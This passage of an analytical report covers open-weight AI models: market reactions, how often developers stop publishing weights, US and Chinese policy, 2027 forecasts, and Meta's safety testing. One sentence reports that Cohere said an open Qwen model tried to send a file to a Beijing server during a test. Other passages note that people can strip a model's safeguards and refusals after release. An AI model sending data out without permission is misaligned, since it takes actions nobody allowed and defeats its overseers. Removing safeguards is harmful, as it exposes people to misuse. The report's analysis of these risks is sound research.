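Taboga compares share prices around two Chinese releases. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and reported very low training costs. Investors wondered whether AI companies would need fewer chips than expected. Moonshot charged $15 per million for Kimi K3, and running a standard set of tests cost only 29% less on K3 than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was a strong new competitor, but it did not show that AI had become much cheaper to build.

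The market took several days to react to R1 but reacted to K3 almost at once, so he used different windows. The table shows the change in closing price from the first date to the last.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
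| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |

The wider market fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. In July 2026, Zhipu and MiniMax, which sell models similar to Moonshot's and little else, lost the most. Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses outside AI, barely moved.

The other prices fit less well. Alphabet has a search engine, a phone platform and a cloud business, yet its shares fell further than futures linked to OpenAI (5.0%) or Anthropic (1.8%). Those futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, however, and their prices may be unreliable. Without prices for Zhipu and MiniMax in January 2025, we can't tell whether R1 would have hurt them as much.

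Taboga calls these results descriptive because he does not try to separate the effects of the releases from those of other news. Companies were reporting earnings during both windows. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chip shares, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. This other news could as easily have hidden part of a release's effect as exaggerated it.

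Moonshot also did not publish K3's weights until 27 July, ten days after the second window ended. Investors knew the weights were coming, but a closed model of the same quality and price might have hurt Zhipu just as much. The share prices are therefore better evidence about competition between model developers than about openness.

His figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, cover a longer period. The four American developers in the table are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

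| Week beginning | All usage, trillion tokens | Closed models from the four American developers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Use of the closed American models grew almost fortyfold while their share fell by nearly two-thirds. Almost all of the drop in share came in the last six months, so R1 did not cause a quick move away from closed models.

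Tokens are also a poor measure of income. Taboga cites a study of mid-2025 usage that found average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, and counting all other usage as open, the four American developers would still have received about 70% of the money spent in the July 2026 week. Prices have changed since, so this is only a rough estimate. OpenRouter also makes switching easy, and companies that buy directly from one developer probably switch more slowly.

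The figures support the claim that cheap models expand the market. Nvidia's quarterly revenue also rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, despite the fears R1 caused. This doesn't show that closed developers will stay profitable, since usage can grow while margins shrink.

### Open and closed releases in the bond market

Investors may interpret open and closed releases differently. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied US government bonds around 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. Earlier research on mostly closed models had found that yields (annual returns) on long-term bonds fell around releases.

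He followed yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. The yield on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The rise was only borderline significant by itself, but the gap between the two groups was highly significant. The gap generally persisted when he changed the length of the window, and it was not explained by any single release or by differences in the models' test scores. Whether an open model was Chinese did not matter either.

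One possible reason is that open models lead more kinds of companies to borrow and invest, which would fit the idea of an expanding market. Investors might instead expect open models to bring faster growth, or a greater risk of catastrophe. Björkegren does not choose between these explanations.

The result is also less certain than it looks from its statistics. Each window covers 31 trading days, and the whole period had only about 700, so an average day falls into about two windows. He handles this overlap by assuming that the effects of different releases add up, and he also assumes that developers choose release dates independently of anything else that moves bonds. The study is a reason not to treat an open release as just a cheaper closed one, but it can't show how long developers will keep publishing.

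### Paying for each new generation

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Stanford University's AI Index put the computing cost of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at about $170 million. The developer must spend this kind of money again for each generation, and each time it can reconsider whether to publish the weights.

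An AI developer has to decide to publish the weights of each new model, whereas a software company's existing licence stays in place unless the company changes it. A developer with a 90% chance of publishing each new flagship would have only a 35% chance of publishing ten in a row, which is five years of releases at two a year.

This should shorten the time that any one developer stays open without a break. But with each new model, a developer that had closed can reopen, as Alibaba and Mistral have done, or a newcomer can attract users with an open model. Good open models may therefore come from a changing group of developers.

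Tan and colleagues want governments to help pay for open models, which could make openness last longer. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions, has received more than 10 million hours of GPU time on public supercomputers, which would be worth about $20 million at $2 an hour. Tan and colleagues admit that OpenEuroLLM's models are still unremarkable compared with Qwen or Kimi. Public money has worked better for specialised models. The nonprofit LAION used public supercomputers to train a model that links sound and text, and people were downloading it 14 million times a month in early 2026.

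### What outsiders give back

A company that hosts someone else's open model sees the conversations that show where the model fails. Tan and colleagues note that this information usually stays with the host, whereas the developer of a closed service can use conversations on its own service to improve its next model. Outsiders also get less material than they used to. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2022 but 39% in 2025.

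A developer that gets little outside help has one less reason to stay open, so it should close sooner. The effect is probably small, because Elasticsearch and Terraform also got very little outside help and both stayed open for at least nine years.

The lack of help is more likely to change the terms of release. A developer that gets no improvements from hosts can instead ask them for money or usage data, as Moonshot has in talks with cloud companies.

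### How quickly do models age?

Models lose popularity faster than ordinary software. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that about half of the site's 1,000 most popular models were replaced from one snapshot to the next. The list of most popular packages on NPM, a large library of JavaScript code, was far more stable.

But a model can be useful long after it stops being the best. According to *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026), leading models stay relevant to researchers for one to two years, far longer than Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was a flagship. Many researchers also don't need a flagship. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) reports that models with seven or eight billion parameters made up 44% of uses of open-weight models of known size.

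The speed at which models become outdated should mainly affect when developers publish weights, since they lose little by giving away a model's weights once they have a better one to sell. Fewer flagships should have their weights released on launch day, while delayed releases could continue for a long time. If a model stays useful for 18 months and its developer waits 71 days to release the weights, as Meta did, outsiders miss about 13% of its useful life, though that is probably the most valuable part.

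For some users, an old open model is much better than an old closed one. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* counted 1,348 papers for which developers had shut down every major closed model used. Nobody can repeat those experiments through an official service, but a researcher who saved an open model's weights can rerun an experiment years later.

### Governments and the decision to publish

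American politicians increasingly see Chinese open models as a security problem. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party compared them to Huawei network equipment, which Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove. The committees also warned that, for a few thousand dollars, people can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest open model, which is good at cyberattacks.

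The companies US lawmakers investigated seem less locked in than the comparison with phone network equipment implies. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States and has paid Alibaba nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system would take six months. That is substantial work, but much less than replacing equipment across a national phone network.

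The United States still had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models by October 2026 (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). One proposed law would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's defence bill would stop the military from using models from ten named Chinese companies, including versions fine-tuned by others. If these became law, an American company that sells software to the government would have to avoid even its own customised version of Qwen.

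Such laws would reduce what Chinese developers gain from publishing, though probably not by much unless they also covered private customers. They could also keep American developers publishing for longer. Another bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). This would give Meta and Amazon another reason to publish.

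#### The rule on remote access to chips

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers computing power, not weights. Chinese companies had been able to get around export limits by renting advanced American chips in other countries, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), wanted to stop this.

Chip exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a Chinese-headquartered company with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also abolished an export category for AI model weights that the previous administration had created.

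Focusing on chips makes sense because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes. Restricting chips could either increase or reduce openness. With fewer chips, Chinese developers would train fewer models, so there would be fewer to publish. But they would also struggle to serve customers themselves, which is a reason to publish the weights and let other companies host them. Releases would probably slow, with no clear change in the share that are open.

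#### What could Beijing do?

China's government could change companies' open-weight decisions much more suddenly. Officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on overseas access to China's best models (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026)). The report appeared on 8 July 2026, but Moonshot still published K3's weights that month, and Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max's in August.

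Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Chinese officials had not considered the risks of recent releases unacceptable. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change their minds, but doubts that fear of political dissent would. A ban could end openness at several leading developers at once, even if publishing was still profitable for all of them, and the history of Redis or Terraform would not help anyone predict that.

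Governments have restricted software before. The United States treated strong encryption programs as munitions until 1996, and in 2000 it began letting people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. Security restrictions can therefore be temporary. Restricting large models may be easier, because only a few companies can train them, while many programmers could write encryption software.

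### Cloud software was also expensive and also aged

Software can also be expensive and become outdated, which is a fair defense of the comparison. Solaris 10 cost, by Sun's account, about three times the estimated cost of Llama 3.1. Old versions of Redis need security fixes, and an old version of Android can't run some new apps.

The important difference between software and model weights is how much work carries over to the next version. Developers can reuse most of a program's code, but a new base model usually needs another expensive training run, even if its developer reuses data and methods.

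Even this difference is smaller between major generations. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on computing to train the base model behind R1, but only about $294,000 on R1's reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Taboga warns that analysts have questioned DeepSeek's cost claims. If the figures are roughly right, improving an existing base model is more like updating software, and outsiders such as Cursor can do it. Developers should then be most likely to stop releasing weights when they introduce a new base model, because outsiders can't make one cheaply.

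Android may be the closest software parallel for a large company such as Meta. Google develops it largely alone and now often publishes the code late, yet it has kept Android open for eighteen years. But Google earns search revenue from other makers' phones, while Meta can use its models in its own apps whether or not anyone else uses them. Meta therefore has less to lose by stopping open releases.

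## What can be forecast about future open-weight releases?

Good open-weight models will very probably keep appearing in 2027, but it is much harder to predict who will publish them. AI developers that open a flagship have withheld a later one about once every two years that they stayed open, far more often than software companies have closed their projects. Knowing a developer's lead or its sources of income helps a little, but it would not have helped predict that Alibaba would close its flagship again in November 2026, 96 days after opening it.

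### How often do open projects close?

The simplest estimate divides the number of closures by the total years that projects stayed open. The table applies it to nine of the software projects already discussed.

| Project | Opened | Reclosed | Years open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSolaris | June 2005 | August 2010 | 5.2 |
| Symbian | February 2010 | December 2010 | 0.8 |
| MongoDB | February 2009 | October 2018 | 9.7 |
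| Elasticsearch | February 2010 | January 2021 | 10.9 |
| Terraform | July 2014 | August 2023 | 9.1 |
| Redis | 2009 | March 2024 | About 15 |
| Eclipse | November 2001 | Still open | 25.1 |
| Kubernetes | June 2014 | Still open | 12.5 |
| PyTorch | January 2017 | Still open | 9.9 |

The six reclosed projects were open for about 51 years in total, a rate of roughly 0.12 closures per project per year. Including Eclipse, Kubernetes and PyTorch, which have not reclosed, raises the total to about 98 years and lowers the rate to 0.06. If a rate r stays constant, the chance that a project is still open after t years is e^(−rt). A new project would have a 55% chance of staying open for five years at the higher rate and 74% at the lower one.

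Adding three projects that stayed open halved the estimated rate of closing, mainly because of selection bias. OpenSolaris and the other five are in the sample because they closed. For any group chosen this way, the method returns one divided by the average time to closing, even if closing is very rare among projects in general. Eclipse and the other two that stayed open aren't a fair sample either, since they are famous and their sponsors gave up control.

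A fair estimate of how often companies move open-source projects to restrictive licences would require a list of every comparable project, and nobody seems to have one. Dawn Foster counted about 18 such moves between 2018 and 2024. If companies controlled 300 comparable projects over those six years, only about 1% of the projects moved each year.

Eclipse's record is also censored, meaning that it stops before the event of interest, here closure, has happened. The calculation therefore includes Eclipse's 25 years so far but no closure.

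Six closures are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the nine projects were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.13. The rate may also change with a project's age. Only Symbian closed in its first five years, so the rate was about 0.02 in that period and about 0.09 afterward. The overall average would have overstated the risk for young projects and understated it for old ones.

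### The rate for AI flagships

The same method gives a much higher closure rate for AI developers. A closure here means a developer whose flagship was open launched a better model and withheld its weights.

| Developer | Years with an open flagship | Closures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.0 | 1 |
| Meta | 3.1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 0.6 | 2 |
| Mistral | 1.2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 3.1 | 0 |
| Moonshot | 1.4 | 0 |
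| Total | 11.4 | 5 |

Five closures in 11.4 years is a rate of 0.44 per year, or about a 35% chance that an open flagship line closes within a year. The plausible range for the rate is wide, from 0.14 to 1.0 per year. Most of the software closures were also milder.

Developers also return to open flagships after closing them, as Alibaba and Mistral have each done once. The developers in the table have had closed flagships for a combined total of about ten years since their first closures, which gives a rate of 0.2 reopenings per year closed. Without OpenAI, which accounts for most of that time, the rate is 0.55.

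A developer that closed and reopened at these rates would have an open flagship between 31% and 56% of the time. If six such developers decided independently, all six flagships would be closed at once only 1% to 11% of the time. This is the main reason to expect that good open models will continue to be released, even though no single developer can be relied on to release them. The independence assumption is weak, because a Chinese government ban would affect three of the six at once.

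### Conditions that should change the odds

A developer that moves well ahead of the free models will probably keep its flagship closed because, according to Habibi's theory, customers will pay for quality they can't download. This forecast would be wrong if developers whose models clearly beat every open alternative usually published the weights within a month or two of launch.

Model sales can also grow to exceed what a developer gains from openness, as in the earlier worked example. The forecast is that the developer will then withhold its flagship or find a way to make money from other hosts. A developer that earned most of its income from model access, yet released its flagships under permissive licences for two years without raising its own prices, would be evidence against this forecast. The forecast allows so many responses that it is hard to refute, so it deserves little credit if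 it proves correct.

How a developer responds to falling behind probably depends on how much money it has. Oracle and Nokia stopped publishing software that was losing to free competitors, while OpenAI, xAI and Meta, which could afford to keep training, opened models that trailed the best. If so, a rich developer that falls behind will publish more, and a poor one will stop training large models. A rich developer that kept all its models closed for years while better ones were free would refute the first prediction. Amazon came close, selling closed Nova models for two years before it released Ergo openly.

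The second half may soon be tested. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would run into funding trouble first, possibly before the end of 2026, and that weaker models would follow three to nine months later.

Companies that sell chips or cloud computing will probably keep publishing the weights of some strong models, because cheap models bring them customers. This forecast will be wrong if Amazon or Nvidia goes a year without publishing a large one. The forecast probably doesn't extend to flagship models, since Google sells cloud computing and designs its own chips but has never published the weights of a Gemini flagship.

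A new owner or a stock-market listing should make tighter terms more likely, because managers come under pressure to increase income. Oracle closed OpenSolaris seven months after buying Sun. MongoDB changed its licence a year after listing, HashiCorp after 20 months and Elastic after 27. But companies tend to list once they are large, which is also when cloud companies start to sell their software, so the listing may not be the cause. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. If neither has withheld a flagship model's weights or tightened its hosting terms by spring 2028, the pattern from software will not have held for them.

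### Would these conditions have predicted 2026?

Habibi published the theory about a developer's lead in 2025, before the decisions in the table. The other conditions are based on older software cases, but their wording in this report came after most of what happened in 2026, so a good fit with the decisions is weaker evidence for them than for Habibi's theory.

| Decision in 2026 | Condition that fits | Was it predictable? |
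|---|---|---|
| Meta withheld Muse Spark, April | Planned model sales | Not from the conditions, though press reports gave warning |
| Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in November | Income from other hosts | No, its lead over other open models pointed to closing |
| Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max, August | Free rival already available | Yes, if Kimi K3 was about as good |
| Meta published Muse Spark 1.2, October | Free rivals already available | Yes |
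| Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max, November | None clearly | No |
| Amazon published Ergo, December | Behind the best free model, and sells cloud computing | Yes, though not the date |

In April, Meta was not yet selling general access to its models, so those sales had not overtaken anything. Someone who had read Zuckerberg's July 2025 warning or Bloomberg's report that December would have made a better forecast than someone applying the theories.

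Meta's October release is a limited success for Habibi's theory. It predicted which models Meta could afford to give away, but not that Meta would return to open weights in 2026.

Alibaba's August release is harder to score because the result depends on which ranking is right. *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July Alibaba called Qwen3.8 second only to Anthropic's Fable 5 but showed no test results. If that ranking was right, Qwen3.8 was ahead of every free model and, under the theory, Alibaba should have kept it closed. If Kimi K3 was roughly as good, Alibaba gave up little by opening Qwen3.8. A forecaster has to choose how to measure a developer's lead in advance, because otherwise the theory can explain either decision.

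#### Alibaba closes again

On 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and kept its weights closed (Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba promised open weights only for smaller versions of the new series. Alibaba could still publish Qwen4-Max's weights later. But when it launched its previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, on 3 August, it said the weights would follow the next week (Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*), and they appeared nine days later.

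Qwen4-Max did not have a clear lead over free models. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days earlier. Alibaba said its model beat K3.1 Pro on coding, but Stan cites more mixed results from Alibaba's own charts. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, which should have made it more likely to release the weights.

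The price is also puzzling. Alibaba charged overseas customers $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, 25% less than it had charged for Qwen3.8-Max. In Xu and colleagues' model, a developer that keeps its customers combines a low price with more openness, but Alibaba lowered its price and became less open. This is weak evidence against their prediction, because Alibaba's new model may cost less to run.

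Several explanations are easy to suggest in hindsight, but none has much evidence behind it. Alibaba may want to keep customers for its own office and coding products. It may also have earned less than it hoped from other hosts. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported in August that it wanted a share of large users' revenue. Or it may have become more cautious after the AI company Cohere said in October that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

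A simpler forecast, that Alibaba would keep its Max models closed as usual, would have been right about Qwen4-Max but wrong about the model before it.

Companies' specific promises have also been fairly reliable over short periods. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max's weights when it said it would, and Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2 as it had promised in August. General statements of principle have been much less reliable. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but withheld Muse Spark less than two years later.

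### How far behind are open models?

The size of the gap between open and closed models affects what a developer gives up by publishing. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days by finding, for each open model, the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that combines many tests.

On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Ergo had overtaken Meta's Muse Spark Open, which had held that position for about seven weeks.

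These figures depend on the date chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by one day each day because no better open model appeared. At launch, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Ergo 175. Comparing launches is therefore safer than comparing two arbitrary dates. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger.

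Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. The research group, which tracks AI progress, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or eight points on its capabilities index, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open models are further behind at cyberattack and defence tasks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models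 on Cyber?*). AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the newer figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

The measured gap between open and closed models also seems to depend on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, even unintentionally, by training on similar questions. According to Interconnects, Chinese open-weight developers pay slightly more attention to benchmark scores than their American competitors do, and closed models are more dependable than open ones with similar scores.

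For general-purpose models, the gap seems to be about three to six months, so a leading developer would probably need to wait about that long before it could publish an old flagship without losing much. Meta waited slightly less, 71 days after launching Muse Spark 1.2, but it was not in the lead. Anthropic or OpenAI would probably have to wait longer, and neither seems to be planning to publish its flagships.

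### What other forecasters expected

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) made its forecast partly as a joke. About six months before that date, Dborin drew a straight line through the shrinking gap on one index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. He didn't believe it, because the average gap across 18 separate measures had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka's method gave a gap of 93 days. Raschka used a different index, so the results aren't fully comparable, but the line was clearly wrong, and the five-month average was about two months too pessimistic.

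Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. The length that open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, in summer 2027. Dborin's similar extrapolation failed, which is a good reason to put little weight on that date.

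*Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gave a 13% chance that an open model would be the best on a major overall ranking for at least 25% of the days in 2027, and a 35–45% chance that one would briefly reach first place. These figures are roughly consistent. The top model typically stays first for about seven weeks, and if leads end at a steady rate, only about 28% of them last the 91 days needed to meet the 25% threshold. Multiplying that by 40%, the midpoint of the range for reaching first place, gives 11%, and an open model might also lead more than once, which would raise the estimate.

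The 35–45% estimate looks too high. No open model had held first place alone, and even Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind on the day its weights came out. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that a gap of about six months will persist, which would make an open model taking the lead very unlikely. Interconnects also predicts that American closed developers will pull ahead, partly because they learn from people who use their products for real work.

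The best published prediction of a release came from State of AI, which publishes an annual report on the industry. Its page *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* predicted that a major laboratory would return to opening frontier models to win over the US administration. The prediction would count as correct if a developer released a near-frontier open model and explicitly linked the decision to American competitiveness or national policy. Zuckerberg's August essay made that link, and Muse Spark Open followed in October. Muse Spark Open is behind Kimi K3, so whether it counts as near-frontier is debatable, but the prediction was close enough to call a success.

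Prediction markets add little to these forecasts. In late 2025, traders in a very small play-money market gave a 54% chance that someone would publish a good model with at least 2.5 trillion parameters before July 2026 (*Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025)). Kimi K3 was large enough, but Moonshot published it on 27 July, almost four weeks after the deadline. Even a forecaster who understands the trend can be wrong about timing by a few weeks, so release forecasts need generous deadlines.

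### Forecasts for 2027

The probabilities in this table are this reference's own judgement as of 5 December 2026. The deadline for each forecast is 31 December 2027 unless the forecast gives another date.

| Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|
| On 3 December 2027, the best open model is between 60 and 200 days behind by Raschka's method | 75% |
| An open model holds first place alone on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for at least one day in 2027 | 15% |
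| Meta publishes another model with at least 100 billion parameters | 75% |
| Meta publishes a language model's weights while it is still Meta's best | 10% |
| Alibaba publishes a language model's weights while it is still Alibaba's best | 45% |
| Moonshot launches a new flagship and has not published its weights 60 days later | 30% |
| Zhipu or MiniMax withholds a new flagship or gives it stricter hosting terms than its last one | 60% |
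| The Chinese government bans its leading developers from publishing their best models' weights | 10% |

The Alibaba figure comes almost directly from the reopening rate excluding OpenAI, which is 0.55 a year and gives a 45% chance over nearly 13 months. Including OpenAI would lower that chance to about 19%, but the higher rate seems more suitable because Alibaba has already opened a flagship twice, in April 2025 and August 2026.

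For Moonshot, the closing rate of 0.44 suggests a probability of about 38%. The lower figure accounts for the income Moonshot gets from other hosts, which it would lose by closing, and for the chance that a chip shortage leaves it with few new flagships to decide about. The two Meta forecasts differ widely because Meta's stated policy is to open good models but usually not its best.

The forecasts are correlated. A Chinese ban would rule out an open Alibaba flagship, make Moonshot much more likely to keep its flagship closed, and probably push the gap past 200 days unless Meta, Amazon or Mistral caught up quickly. A policy change in Beijing should therefore shift most of the forecasts in the table, while a closed flagship from Moonshot alone should shift only a few.

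## How does the plan to publish weights change a developer's own safety work?

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to do most of its safety work before release, because afterwards it can't see how people use the model, correct every copy or withdraw it. Meta and OpenAI both test models harder when they may publish them. It is less clear that the test results decide which models they publish, because the most dangerous models are usually also the most profitable to keep closed, so safety and profit tend to favour the same decision.

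### What the developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and put other controls around it. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 edition of its rules for dangerous capabilities, these controls include filters on requests and answers, limits on use, identity checks and logs. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and people who have the weights can remove those refusals.

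Because Anthropic hosted Fable 5, it could shut the model down in June 2026 and later bring it back with a new filter. If it had published the weights, a fix would have reached only the people who chose to download it, and anyone who wanted to exploit the flaw would have kept the old version.

Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous flaw 30 days after launch. If it hosts the model and fixes the flaw that day, people have had 30 days to exploit it. If the weights are public and the model stays useful for 18 months, people have all 18 months, about 18 times as long. Finding the flaw before release is therefore worth much more to a developer that publishes its weights.

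Hosting companies can restore some control by monitoring their customers, and Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 requires the largest hosts to pass a safety review. But some users can run models without a host. Meta advertises that even a model as large as Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers.

Publishing weights also has a safety benefit, because outside researchers can examine the model directly. Meta expects this to improve risk testing generally. The benefit goes mostly to later models, though, since the developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights.

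A developer can also host a model for a while before publishing it, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2, and watch for misuse. This is useful, but finding little misuse is only limited evidence that the weights are safe to publish, because the people who worry safety researchers most will do things with the weights that a hosted service doesn't allow.

### How Meta tests a model it may publish

Meta's April framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. Meta first rates each model without safeguards:

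- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophes that Meta has modelled.
- **High:** releasing the model could substantially contribute to one. Meta may release it only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical:** even continuing to develop the model could contribute, or releasing it would make an attack possible that otherwise wouldn't be, and Meta can't reduce that risk.

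Meta's safety tests depend on how it plans to release the model. If the model will only be hosted, testers act as skilled attackers who can only send it requests. If Meta may publish the weights, testers also have to consider attackers who train the model further, so they train it in the dangerous subject themselves to estimate the most it could do. The same model could therefore be rated moderate risk as a hosted service but high risk as a download.

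In cybersecurity, testers start with simple hacking puzzles and measure the chance that the model solves a puzzle at least once in ten attempts. If that chance reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model high and holds back the release until it has run harder tests. In one of these, the model must try to break into a realistic company network without setting off standard alarms. The 75% threshold is cautious, because a model that solved each puzzle only 13% of the time would reach it over ten independent attempts.

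In the framework's example of acceptable safeguards for biology, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of questions that could help someone develop biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around its refusals. Meta says it may require more for riskier releases. The 40% figure might be tolerable for a service that also filters requests and bans users, but refusal rates are weak evidence that a model is safe when people can remove its refusals.

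### What Meta found in 2026

Meta judged Muse Spark's risk acceptable after adding safeguards, but its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* limits this judgement to the model's use within Meta's own assistant, Meta AI. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a variant of the model, similarly limits its "moderate or lower" rating to a chat interface. Neither assessment would apply to published weights.

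The next version raised concerns in two areas instead of one. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) could not rule out high risk, before safeguards, in cybersecurity or in chemistry and biology. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar result in chemistry and biology for Muse Wonder, the closed flagship that Meta launched in October.

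The much smaller Muse Glimmer was an easier case. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates it moderate or lower in all three areas, but marks the ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control as "inferred". This presumably means Meta worked them out from other results instead of testing Glimmer fully.

| Model, 2026 | Weights | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April | Closed | Chemical and biological risk probably high | Acceptable within Meta AI |
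| Muse Spark 1.1, July | Closed | High risk not ruled out in chemistry and biology or in cybersecurity | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Wonder, October | Closed | High risk not ruled out in chemistry and biology | Moderate or lower |

Muse Spark Open is almost certainly version 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta published it and kept Muse Wonder closed, although it had reported possible high risk in more areas for the previous version, 1.1, than for Muse Wonder. The ratings alone don't explain this choice, but "high" covers a wide range, and Muse Wonder may be more dangerous within it.

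The extra training may have made Muse Spark Open safe enough to publish. Meta reported "strong safeguards" and said the model met its thresholds for release. But its announcement doesn't address the important question of whether those safeguards still worked after testers had trained the model further, or whether the model was too weak to be dangerous even without them. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report later.

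When Meta updated its framework, it promised reports that would show where its tests had fallen short. For an open release, such a report should come out before the weights do. Outsiders who find a weakness in the report can persuade a company to change a hosted model, but they can't do much about weights that thousands of people already have.

In May, Wang gave biological risk as a reason for not opening Muse Spark, yet five months later Meta opened a newer model from the same series. He could have been right both times if the extra training solved the problem. But the commercial reasons for keeping the model closed had also weakened by then.

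### Changing the rules just before a launch

Meta updated its framework on 7 April 2026, one day before it launched Muse Spark, a model whose chemical and biological risk was probably high before safeguards. Meta changed the label for high risk from "Do not release" in the previous version (Meta, 2025) to "Deploy with mitigations", and the label for critical risk from "Stop development" to "Develop with mitigations".

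The change was smaller than the labels make it seem, although it looks like a rule rewritten to fit a product. Under the old rules, staff also had to reduce a high-risk model's danger to moderate, so those rules might have allowed the same launch. Meta also tightened the rules in other ways. The old version counted a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack. The new version added models that could substantially contribute to an attack while still in development. Meta also added loss of control as a risk and promised a public report for each major release.

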